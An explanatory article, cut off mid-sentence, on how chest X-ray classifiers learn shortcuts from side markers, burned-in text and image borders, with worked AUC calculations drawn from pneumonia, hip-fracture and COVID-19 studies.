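# Borders and markers as shortcuts in medical image classifiers, and cropping or lung masking as a remedy

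## Markers, text and borders in medical images

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on thousands of images labelled with a diagnosis. Besides anatomy, a chest X-ray usually shows a letter marking the patient's left or right side, often some printed text, and a border where the beam, the film or the image file ended. These features are not evidence of disease, but they differ between hospitals, and so does how ill the patients are. A network can therefore come to rely on the markers, text and borders instead of signs of the disease. It then does well on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data but may do badly on images from elsewhere.

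Researchers commonly try either a fixed crop, which cuts the same percentage off chosen sides of every image, or a lung mask, which identifies the lung pixels so that the rest can be blanked. How well either remedy works depends on what lies outside the lungs and how it got there.

### From exposure to network input

For an adult's chest X-ray, the radiographer usually stands the patient against a flat detector of about 35 by 43 cm and fixes a small lead letter, L or R, near the edge of the area that the beam will cover. This side marker (also called a laterality marker or token) appears white in the image because lead blocks X-rays. Some markers also bear the radiographer's initials. Filice and Frantz (2019), in *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs*, suspected that an initial R or L could mislead a network trained to tell left from right. Initials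 also link an image to one radiographer, and so to one hospital.

The radiographer then narrows the beam with the collimator, a set of metal shutters between the X-ray tube and the patient. A narrower beam lowers the dose and reduces the scattered radiation that degrades the image. The shutters leave a straight-sided shadow around the chest. This shadow is one kind of border, which is the non-anatomical rim of an image.

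This shadow is more complex than a plain black frame. *A Realistic Collimated X-Ray Image Simulation Pipeline* (El-Zein, Eckert and colleagues, 2024) describes what a realistic simulation of it must include. The edge is blurred because X-rays leave the tube from a small area rather than a single point. The shutters let through 2% to 4% of the beam, and radiation scattered inside the patient adds a similar amount. The shadow is also noisier, because the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the square root of the fraction of photons that get through. Behind a shutter that passes 4%, the ratio is a fifth of its value in the open beam. The whole rectangle may also be tilted if the patient is bedridden. A simple brightness threshold will therefore often fail to find the border.

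Radiographers set the shutters more tightly in some places than in others. Aloufi, Gameraddin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of X-ray Beam Collimation in Adult Chest Radiography*, measured 80 chest X-rays from three centres in the Madinah region of Saudi Arabia. The region of diagnostic interest filled 47%, 59% and 49% of the image at the three centres. It filled 51% in women and 57% in men. Two of the centres supplied only 14 images each, so the figures are rough, but the framing alone held some information about the hospital and the patient's sex.

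After the exposure, software turns the raw signal into a viewable picture. *Practical guidelines for radiographers to improve computed radiography image quality* notes that most such software relies on finding the collimator edge to set the contrast, so an error in locating the edge can change how the lungs look. The radiographer may then crop the picture on screen. Hayre, Makanjee and Lewis (2023), in *Collimation and cropping in diagnostic radiography*, describe "collimation creep", in which radiographers expose a wider field than they need because they know they can crop it later. The edge in the image a network receives may therefore come from the collimator or from later cropping.

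Text is added at about the same stage. The console or the hospital archive can write words such as "PORTABLE" into the picture, and the radiographer can add a digital L or R in place of a lead one. DICOM, the standard file format for hospital images, has separate metadata fields for such facts, but burned-in text is part of the pixels and survives any change of format. *MIMIC-CXR*, a paper describing a public collection of chest X-rays and their written reports, explains that identifying details had to be removed from the pixel values as well as from the metadata. Protecting patients' privacy does not require removing side markers or the word "PORTABLE".

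Some images were scanned from film or copied from publications before they entered a dataset. Hospitals have scanned older X-rays from film, and these scans include the edge of the film and sometimes part of the scanner's frame. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (2020) gathered X-rays from websites and the PDFs of articles, and acknowledged having no control over what had happened to an image between the hospital archive and publication. *COVID-19-CT-CXR* (2020) used software to split the multi-panel figures of published papers and keep the panels that showed chest images. Figures in papers often have arrows and letters on them, which remain in the extracted images. *Data Augmentation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Motamed, Rogalla and Khalvati, 2021) shows samples from COVIDx, a popular compilation, in which the COVID-19 images share annotations at the top left and the pneumonia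 images share an R on the left.

The last step is converting the image to the network's input size, usually a small square. Quinsten, Umutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning*, reduced each image from 12 bits to 8 (from 4,096 grey levels to 256) and then rescaled it to 256 by 256 pixels. X-rays are seldom square, so developers have to either stretch them or add blank pixels, known as padding. An upright image of 35 by 43 cm, padded to a square of 256 pixels, gets blank strips about 24 pixels wide on the left and right. If the radiographer turned the detector sideways, the strips are at the top and bottom instead, so padding shows the image's original shape. Filice and Frantz stretched their images and then added a black border 26 pixels wide, because in their early trials it seemed to help the network with markers at the edge.

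### Why hospitals keep side markers

Hospitals have good reasons to use side markers, even though classifier research would be easier without them. Much of the body is symmetrical, and the position of the heart is not always a reliable guide to left and right, because in situs inversus the organs are mirrored. Barry, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use*, describe two cases from a neonatal intensive care unit in which a chest X-ray had no marker and doctors put a drain into the wrong side of the chest, and one of the babies died.

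Professional bodies therefore want a marker on every image. The British Society of Radiographers' *Use of anatomical side markers* (2014) calls for a marker in the beam during exposure, treats one added later as a "safety net", and notes that any X-ray may become evidence in court. The Society affirmed the guidance in 2024. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Which side is which?* sets an audit target of 100%.

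Some laws also require these marks. The Oregon Administrative Rules' *OAR 811-030-0030*, which apply to chiropractors, require a right or left marker and the location of the X-ray department on each film. For mammograms, US federal regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code, require the side and view, the name and location of the facility and the identity of the technologist, all placed clear of the anatomy. Some rules also concern borders. Under the eCFR's *Chest radiograph specifications* for coal miners, an inspector must be able to tell from the film that the operator limited the beam, which is called collimation. Utah's rules, as reproduced by Justia, accept a visible edge on three sides or corners as proof of collimation.

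Hospitals do not always follow the rules, and the error rate varies between studies. Barry and colleagues checked 400 images from an Australian women's and children's hospital and found that 22 had no marker and one had the wrong marker. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* (Chung, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), done at the same hospital a few years later, found four unmarked and four wrongly marked images among 421. It also cites five earlier studies, whose rates of missing markers range from 1% to 40.8%.

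For a classifier, how many images have a marker matters less than which patients lack one. In the audit by Barry and colleagues, markers were missing from 11 of 56 chest X-rays and from more than half of the mobile examinations, which radiographers take at the bedside when patients are too ill to move. Transfer to the hospital's viewing system cropped the mobile images, which may have cut off some digital markers. Chung and colleagues found lead markers that met their best-practice standard on 23.5% of the images from the X-ray department and on none of the 56 mobile ones. Both audits come from one children's hospital, and others may differ, but there the presence and type of marker were associated with how sick the patient was.

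Metadata cannot yet replace side markers. At Filice and Frantz's hospital group, which produces about 500,000 radiographs a year, up to half had no side properly encoded in the file.

Researchers can remove markers from their own copies of the images, but this takes some care. Quinsten and colleagues wanted a network to tell left knees from right ones by the bones, and expected it to "cheat" by using the marker. They therefore cropped every training image to an area without a marker. Radiographers put the R on the patient's right and the L on the left, so a black rectangle painted over the marker would still have revealed the side by its position.

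### How a classifier learns, and how researchers score it

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, so a 256 by 256 image is 65,536 numbers. The network combines these numbers in many layers, using millions of adjustable weights, to produce a score between 0 and 1. During training, a program compares each image's score with its label (1 for disease, 0 for none) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. In large chest X-ray collections, the labels tend to come from software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports.

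During training, a network can learn any pattern of pixels that lowers the error, whether or not it is in the lungs. Side markers are easy to learn. Filice and Frantz's network identified L and R on bone X-rays almost perfectly, including a few markers that the image edge had partly cut off and that the researchers had classed as unreadable.

The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. For example, a test might have five X-rays: two with pneumonia, scored 0.9 and 0.5, and three healthy ones, scored 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. These form six pairs of one diseased and one healthy image. The diseased image scores higher in all but one pair (0.5 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect model reaches 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5.

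Suppose that the word "PORTABLE" appears on both pneumonia images and on none of the healthy ones, and that a network only detects this word. Its AUC is 1.0. At a second hospital, which prints the word on every image, all five images get the same score, and since ties count as half, the AUC is 0.5. The word is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease, so it can fail elsewhere.

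The source of the test images therefore matters. An internal test uses unseen images from the training hospitals, where the shortcut still works, while an external test uses images from other hospitals. The gap between internal and external results became well known through pneumonia classifiers trained on X-rays from three hospital systems. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images from the CheXpert collection to recognise pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.81 on other CheXpert images and 0.74 on images from a different collection, NIH-CXR14. Such a drop does not prove that the networks used a shortcut, since patients, machines and labelling also differ between collections. A good external result does not rule out a shortcut either, because two hospitals can share the same one.

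### Signals at the margin, over the body and throughout the image

Chest drains are a shortcut common across hospitals. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a pneumothorax, so a drain in the image shows that somebody has already made the diagnosis. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested their networks separately on pneumothorax cases with and without drains. The AUC was 0.85 on CheXpert and 0.81 on NIH-CXR14 with drains, but 0.77 and 0.66 without them. The networks therefore performed worse on untreated patients, who most need a detector.

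Markers, text, collimator and film edges, and padding are mostly at the margin of the image, where a crop or a mask can remove them. Drains, other tubes and electrodes lie over the anatomy, often across the lungs, and a lung mask does not remove the parts that cross the lungs.

Other signals, such as brightness, contrast, noise and sharpness, vary with the machine and its settings and affect the whole image. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tests both localized and image-wide signals, adding small squares to imitate hospital tags and treatment devices, and faint noise over the whole picture to imitate scanners and protocols. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) names differences in image resolution as another possible source. People may not be able to see such cues,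 as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out, which makes them harder to find than a letter in the corner.

Recent networks still encode all of this. *DDxBasis* (2026) examines the main features a large pretrained image model uses to separate chest diagnoses. They include pleural fluid and heart size, but also the film's brightness, the direction in which the beam crossed the chest, and the film's rotation, which shows up as black corners.

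Cropping and masking mainly remove features at the margin, and even then they may not remove the effects of those features on the rest of the image. For example, if software has used the collimator edge to set an image's contrast, cropping out the edge afterwards does not change the contrast.

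## How a marker or border comes to predict a diagnosis

A side marker can be correlated with pneumonia because the marker's appearance and the patient's chance of having pneumonia both depend on where the patient had the X-ray. For example, pneumonia is more common in a ward of bedridden patients than in an outpatient clinic. When researchers pool images from hospitals with different rates of pneumonia, the marker predicts the label because it shows which hospital the image came from.

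A network can use the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia only if pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another and the hospitals' images look different, such as in their markers or borders. The same reasoning applies to wards and scanners within one hospital.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration. It used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

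The researchers give two reasons for this gap. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labelling also differed. At Mount Sinai, the software labelled an image positive even if the radiologist's report only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Part of the gap therefore came from how the reports were converted into labels, but a network trained on those labels cannot distinguish this from a difference in illness.

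Zech and colleagues trained a standard network on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images, and on both together. They kept each patient's images in a single group (training, tuning or testing) and used the Indiana images only as an external test. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

| Training images | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
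| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 internally and 0.815 in Indiana. The second figure is the highest in the Indiana column, so the drop does not show that pooling the data made the network worse at new hospitals. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, however, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The network did much better than those trained at a single hospital only when the test mixed images from both hospitals. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, about the same as the single-hospital networks.

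Zech and colleagues then trained a source classifier, a network that predicts which hospital an image came from. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). Heat maps of its decisions showed strong contributions from the corners of the image and, in individual X-rays, from the metal side marker. However, the network did not need the marker. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so information identifying the hospital extended well beyond the margin.

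### What knowing the hospital is worth

A short calculation shows how much of the 0.931 could come from identifying the hospital alone. Suppose a model ignores the patient and scores every Mount Sinai image 1 and every NIH image 0. Its true positive rate, *t*, is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and its false positive rate, *f*, is the share of images without pneumonia that come from Mount Sinai.

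In a random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without, the pneumonia image wins outright if it is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, which has probability *t*(1 − *f*). They tie if both come from the same hospital, which has probability *tf* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *f*). Ties count as half, so adding the first probability to half the second gives

AUC = (1 + *t* − *f*) / 2.

The test set had 8,388 Mount Sinai images, 34.2% of them with pneumonia, and 22,062 NIH images, 1.2% of them with pneumonia. That gives about 2,869 images with pneumonia and 5,519 without from Mount Sinai, and about 265 with and 21,797 without from the NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 2,869 of the 3,134 images with pneumonia (*t* = 0.915) and 5,519 of the 27,316 without (*f* = 0.202). A classifier that scored images only by hospital, with Mount Sinai higher, would have an AUC of (1 + 0.915 − 0.202)/2, or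 about 0.857.

Zech and colleagues ran this trivial model on the test set and reported an AUC of 0.861. The calculated AUC is slightly lower because it uses the 34.2% pneumonia rate for all Mount Sinai images, and the rate in the test images was slightly higher. The study's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply a test rate of about 35.8%, which raises the calculated AUC to 0.860.

A model that uses no information about the lungs thus scores higher than both of the networks that Zech and colleagues trained and tested within a single hospital (0.750 and 0.802). It does so because nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the pooled test set match a pneumonia image from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free image from the NIH, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank all of these correctly. To reach 0.931 overall with only 0.805 and 0.733 inside the two hospitals, the jointly trained network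 must have ranked about 98% or more of these cross-hospital pairs correctly. Sicker lungs at Mount Sinai may explain some of this accuracy, but signs of disease that worked only moderately well within each hospital are unlikely to work almost perfectly between them.

### Changing only the prevalence

The three hospitals differed in many ways besides how common pneumonia was, so Zech and colleagues also built five artificial cohorts. Each had 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients, and 5% of the combined patients had pneumonia. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. The table also lists the AUC, calculated with the formula above, for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone.

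| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone (calculated) | Internal test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the networks did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those hospitals. As the difference in prevalence grew in either direction, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. The confidence intervals for Indiana are wide and overlap, so the size of the external decline is uncertain, but the gap between the internal and Indiana AUCs clearly widened. This is the study's strongest evidence that the networks were using the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the researchers held the total number of patients and the overall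 prevalence of pneumonia constant.

It does not show which part of the image the networks used. The side marker was one of many candidates, and to isolate its contribution, researchers have to change the image, for example by swapping markers between X-rays with and without COVID-19.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in other collections. They paired up four large public X-ray datasets and compared networks trained on one dataset with networks trained on two. Pneumonia ranged from 1.3% of images in one dataset to 6.8% in another. They divided the test images into four groups by hospital and diagnosis, and measured accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second dataset lowered that accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though the test images included some from the added hospital. In 37 of those 47 settings, accuracy rose for patients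 whose diagnosis matched what one would guess from their hospital and fell for the rest, as expected if the network was relying on the hospital.

The effect of extra data depended on the disease. It nearly always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and often hurt with pneumonia, although the prevalence of both varied a lot between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network can rely less on other clues.

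### Wards and scanners within one hospital

The problem remains even when a network is trained and used at the same hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the portable X-rays from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department.

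The researchers only found out afterwards how the network could tell images from the wards and the emergency department apart. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with the greyscale inverted, so that air looked white, and these images also had distinctive text giving the side and noting the use of a portable scanner. The text and the greyscale each identified the department, so cropping off the text would have left the inversion as a cue.

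In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues studied 23,602 hip X-rays from one hospital system. From the image alone, their networks could identify the scanner model (AUC 1.00), the scanner's manufacturer (0.98) and, less reliably, whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). They predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.78. A model given no image, only facts about the hospital's procedures such as the scanner, the department and the priority, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

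They then chose healthy comparison patients who resembled the fracture patients in more and more respects. Matching on age and sex left the fracture AUC almost unchanged at 0.76. Matching on all the patient variables, including recent falls and pain, lowered it to 0.67. Once they also matched on the scanner and other hospital variables, it was 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

Not every classifier seems to work this way. When Badgeley and colleagues applied the same test to another group's hip fracture network, its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, although they had fewer variables to match on. Information about the scanner seems to add little when a network already detects fractures well. The network with an AUC of 0.78 was trained on only 572 X-rays with fractures, which may have been too few for it to learn what a fracture looks like.

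### Why networks learn these features so readily

When a marker correlates with a diagnosis, a network can use it to predict that diagnosis. Whether it does depends on how the marker compares with the signs of disease, and side markers, text and borders have several advantages over those signs.

The first is contrast. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied an artificial task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each example was a list of 300 numbers. One number always equalled the correct label (+1 or −1), so a model could classify every example correctly using it alone. Another was a shortcut that agreed with the label in 90% of examples but was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. The trained model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but it scored below 40% on new examples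 in which the shortcut usually disagreed with the label.

This happens because, in the first step of training, the program changes each weight in proportion to the average of the label multiplied by the corresponding input. This average is 1 for the perfect feature and 10 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 8, for the shortcut, so the shortcut's weight starts growing eight times as fast. The model then multiplies that weight by an input ten times as large, so the shortcut's effect on the score grows eighty times as fast. Soon the model classifies 90% of the examples correctly with little remaining error, so those examples cause little further learning. It fits the other 10% by memorising their noise, which is useless on new data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar result for a class of simplified neural networks, which learn a shortcut first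 if its strength, discounted for the cases where it is wrong, exceeds that of the real feature.

In an X-ray, a large number corresponds to a large difference in brightness. A lead letter is almost white and often lies on the black background beside the body, whereas early pneumonia is a faint haze over lung tissue that is already grey.

A marker's small size can make a network less likely to rely on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They trained a network on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network favoured whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably. A side marker covers far fewer pixels than a lung. Padding, a wide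 collimator shadow or an inverted greyscale covers many more pixels than a marker, so on this account networks should be more likely to rely on some borders than on side markers.

Markers are small, but their consistency helps a network learn them. Pneumonia can appear in either lung, at any height and in many shapes, while a hospital's R looks the same every time and is usually in about the same place. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* provides a rough test of how much position matters. It added a small square to chest X-rays so that the square was correlated with pneumothorax, then compared the network's detection rate when the square fitted the training pattern with the rate when it did not. With a correlation setting of 85%, the rates differed by 74 percentage points for a square in a fixed position and 42 for one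 that moved around. At 75%, the differences were 39 and 20 points, against about 2 for a network trained without squares. The correlation therefore does not need to be close to perfect for a network to rely on the square, and a fixed position roughly doubles the effect at these settings.

Markers also stay readable when an image is shrunk to the network's input size. If an image 43 cm high becomes 224 pixels high, each pixel covers about 1.9 mm. A letter 15 mm high is still about eight pixels tall, while fine detail in the lungs is lost. Zech and colleagues warn that shrinking images this much can increase a network's reliance on features unrelated to the disease.

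### Why training does not correct the mistake

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which depends only on the score and the label, not on where in the image the evidence came from. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer.

In pooled data, a model can lower its loss by using the hospital an image came from to predict the diagnosis. About 10.3% of the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images had a pneumonia label. A model that gives every image a probability of 10.3% has an average loss of 0.331. If it instead gives Mount Sinai images 34.2% and NIH images 1.2%, the loss falls by about a third, to 0.224, without any information about the patient's lungs. Using the hospital also improves the model's score on an internal test, because the test images come from the same hospitals.

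More data will not necessarily help either. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes learning as a trade-off between a rule's complexity, which counts once, and its errors, which add up over every example. With few examples, a simple but unreliable rule gives the best trade-off, but as the number of examples grows, a better rule becomes worth its added complexity. This is the usual argument for larger datasets, but it also applies to shortcuts. If the image reveals where it came from, the most accurate rule for the training data is to infer the source and apply that source's disease rate, and a large enough dataset will make this rule worthwhile even when the source is hard to recognise.

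They tested this on handwritten digits with a watermark in the last column of pixels. Each source had its own set of watermark patterns, which the network had to memorise before it could use them. Networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate amounts of data, then relied on it less as they learned the watermarks. The theory accurately predicted the points at which networks would switch features (a correlation of 0.976 across their configurations). Handwritten digits are very different from X-rays, and a hospital's side marker is much easier to learn than a large set of arbitrary patterns, so a network should, if anything, pick it up sooner.

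Text may have a further advantage as a shortcut because most developers start from a network trained on ordinary photographs. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses components called attention heads to control how much it draws on each patch. One of its 144 heads focused on the top left corner, where the text was, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. Local contrast in the corner predicted this focus, but brightness did not. When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs in those 123 images rose by about half on average.

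The head behaved this way before the network had been trained on any X-rays, so it had not learned a link between text and disease. After further training on X-rays, 121 of the 123 images still triggered the behaviour. Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute this to the loss, which never penalises attention to text that correlates with the label, though they trained on only 200 images.

The head's attention to the text does not show that the classifier relies on the text, however. Switching the head off in a trained classifier changed 4.9% of the diagnoses for images that triggered it and 5.2% for the others. Switching off two more heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores information about the text in many places, so removing a few heads makes no difference. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the text had little influence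 on these diagnoses.

### Where in the network the shortcut appears

A network's early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and texture, and its later layers respond to larger, more complex shapes. Researchers can examine a layer with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that predicts the diagnosis from that layer's output alone. If a probe on an early layer already predicts the diagnosis with high confidence, the network has probably learned an easy cue.

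*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* compares probes on networks trained with and without artificial shortcuts. It found that faint noise over the whole image made the probes overconfident in the earliest layers, while a small square, used to represent a hospital tag, had little effect until the later layers. Noise is a simple texture, but the network has to distinguish a square from everything else in the picture.

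*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) measures how much each part of a network contributes to the errors that a shortcut causes. Tsoy and Konstantinov blended a handwritten digit into the top left corner of small colour photographs so that the digit nearly always matched the photograph's category. This raised the error rate of one common network, ResNet-18, from 4.3% to 25.3% on photographs where the digit was uninformative. They then took pairs of networks that shared some layers and trained the remaining layers of one network on photographs with the misleading digits, and those of the other on photographs with uninformative ones.

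The early and middle parts of the network learned to represent the digit, and the final layer accounted for most of the loss of information about the actual subject of the photograph. In ResNet-18, the fourth of six blocks contributed most to representing the digit, which is broadly consistent with the late appearance of the square in X-rays. In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks contributed most. A method that repairs only one chosen layer is therefore unlikely to work for every network.

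Both of those studies used artificial shortcuts. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for real shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. They attached 17 probes to its image network and compared patients with and without chest drains, patients X-rayed on two makes of scanner, and male and female patients. They did not test side markers, burned-in text or borders as shortcuts.

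For pneumothorax, the probes' confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks and then rose sharply for patients who had the disease. This late rise resembles the pattern for the artificial square. Among patients without pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. The drain labels were unreliable, though. The researchers looked at five images from patients without pneumothorax and found drains in three that software had labelled as having none.

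The scanner comparison is more relevant to markers, but its result is ambiguous. In a second dataset, confidence for pneumothorax jumped at the third block, as it had for artificial noise, which could mean that the model was responding to the texture of each scanner's images. However, images from one of the two makes of scanner also had an R in the corner, and Pedersen and colleagues say there is not enough evidence to tell whether the scanner or the marker caused the jump. The test set also had only four pneumothorax cases from that make. Cardiomegaly had far more cases, and its curves were similar for the two makes, with no sign of a shortcut.

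## Testing whether a model relies on markers and image edges

A network may or may not rely on a side marker that predicts a diagnosis. Researchers can check by testing the network on images from other hospitals, mapping which pixels influenced its score, training another network to redraw X-rays as the opposite diagnosis, or editing the marker to see whether the score changes. Editing the marker gives the strongest evidence because the rest of the image stays the same.

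*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) reports all of these tests on networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), describes the study more fully.

### Why separate sources are the worst case

In 2020, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so many developers took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets in this way. They modeled the web–NIH dataset on the training data of several well-known classifiers, with positive images from the web-sourced COVID-19 Image Data Collection and negative images from the NIH. The images in the Spanish dataset all come from one region, although its two collections cover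 different periods and the negative images come from a single hospital. They trained a network on each dataset and used the other as the external test set.

| Dataset | COVID-19 collection | Negative collection | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web–NIH | 408 images, 262 patients | 112,120 images, 30,805 patients | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish | 1,596 images, 1,015 patients | 96,270 images, 63,939 patients | 0.995 | 0.70 |

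The AUC of a model that uses only an image's source is again (1 + *t* − *f*)/2, where *t* and *f* are the shares of positive and negative images that come from the COVID-19 collection. In the Spanish dataset, *t* is 1 and *f* is 0, so the AUC is 1.0. In the web–NIH dataset, 96 of the 408 web images show patients without COVID-19, which lowers the AUC only to 0.9996. The equivalent AUC for Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data was 0.861.

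When all or nearly all patients from a source have the same diagnosis, a network that can recognise the source improves its predictions very little by using the lungs. In the pneumonia data, a network that looked only at the hospital would have given thousands of Mount Sinai patients without pneumonia the same score as those with it. The COVID-19 datasets contain few or no such counterexamples. If all patients from a source have the same diagnosis, developers also cannot measure the AUC within that source, because there are no pairs of patients with and without the disease to rank.

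Unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular group of corrective methods, also fails when source and diagnosis coincide. These methods train a network not to use differences between sources, which in this case are also the differences between diagnoses.

### Testing at other hospitals

Both networks did almost perfectly on unseen images from their own dataset and much worse on images from the other dataset. The web–NIH network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the Spanish network lost about 60%. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish dataset to cause fewer problems because its images came from one region.

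The researchers tested two other possible causes of such a drop. The first was the design of the network. DeGrave reports results for nine other designs, including three that earlier teams had built specifically for COVID-19, and none had an external AUC above 0.80. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team trained hundreds of networks in all, because chance variation in training can produce different networks from the same instructions.

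The second was a difference in labelling. Papers tend to print X-rays with visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive even when the lungs look normal. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted possible signs of COVID-19. The internal AUC was then 0.973 and the external AUC 0.74, so most of the gap remained.

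DeGrave and colleagues kept the Spanish positive images but replaced the negative ones with 3,086 images from the same hospitals and period. The new dataset was about a twentieth of the size, yet the AUC on the web–NIH images rose from 0.70 to 0.80, and internal and external results differed little. This is good evidence that taking positive and negative images from separate sources had caused much of the earlier gap, though it does not identify the features the networks had used.

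An external test exposes a shortcut only if it stops working at the new hospital. The direction of the X-ray beam is one such shortcut here. In the Spanish dataset, 58.1% of the images in the COVID-19 collection and 4.7% of the negative ones were anteroposterior (AP), with the beam entering through the front of the chest. In the web–NIH dataset, the shares were 26% and 40%. By the same formula, a classifier that called every AP image positive would have an AUC of about 0.77 on the Spanish images and 0.43, worse than guessing, on the web–NIH images.

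The external test would not reveal a classifier's reliance on the patient's sex, however, because men made up a larger share of the COVID-19 collection than of the negative one in both datasets, by about eight percentage points. A classifier that used only sex would therefore have an AUC of about 0.54 on either dataset. Networks can easily recognise sex from the images. Those that DeGrave and colleagues trained to recognise sex or beam direction had AUCs of at least 0.949 on both internal and external images.

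Sex alone is a weak predictor of COVID-19, but patients' position may be a stronger one. In both datasets, COVID-19 patients' shoulders tended to be closer to the top of the image. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their networks' performance. They did not measure this directly, but inferred it from how much performance dropped on external data and from finding shortcuts that also work on that data.

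### What saliency maps can and cannot show

A saliency map is a heat map that estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the model's output. DeGrave and colleagues made theirs with a method called Expected Gradients. It takes a random COVID-negative training image, *x*′, as a reference and gradually fades it into the image of interest, *x*. At a random point in the fade, it measures how quickly the score *f* changes as pixel *i* gets brighter, and multiplies this by the difference in that pixel between the two images. The pixel's importance is the average over many references and many points:

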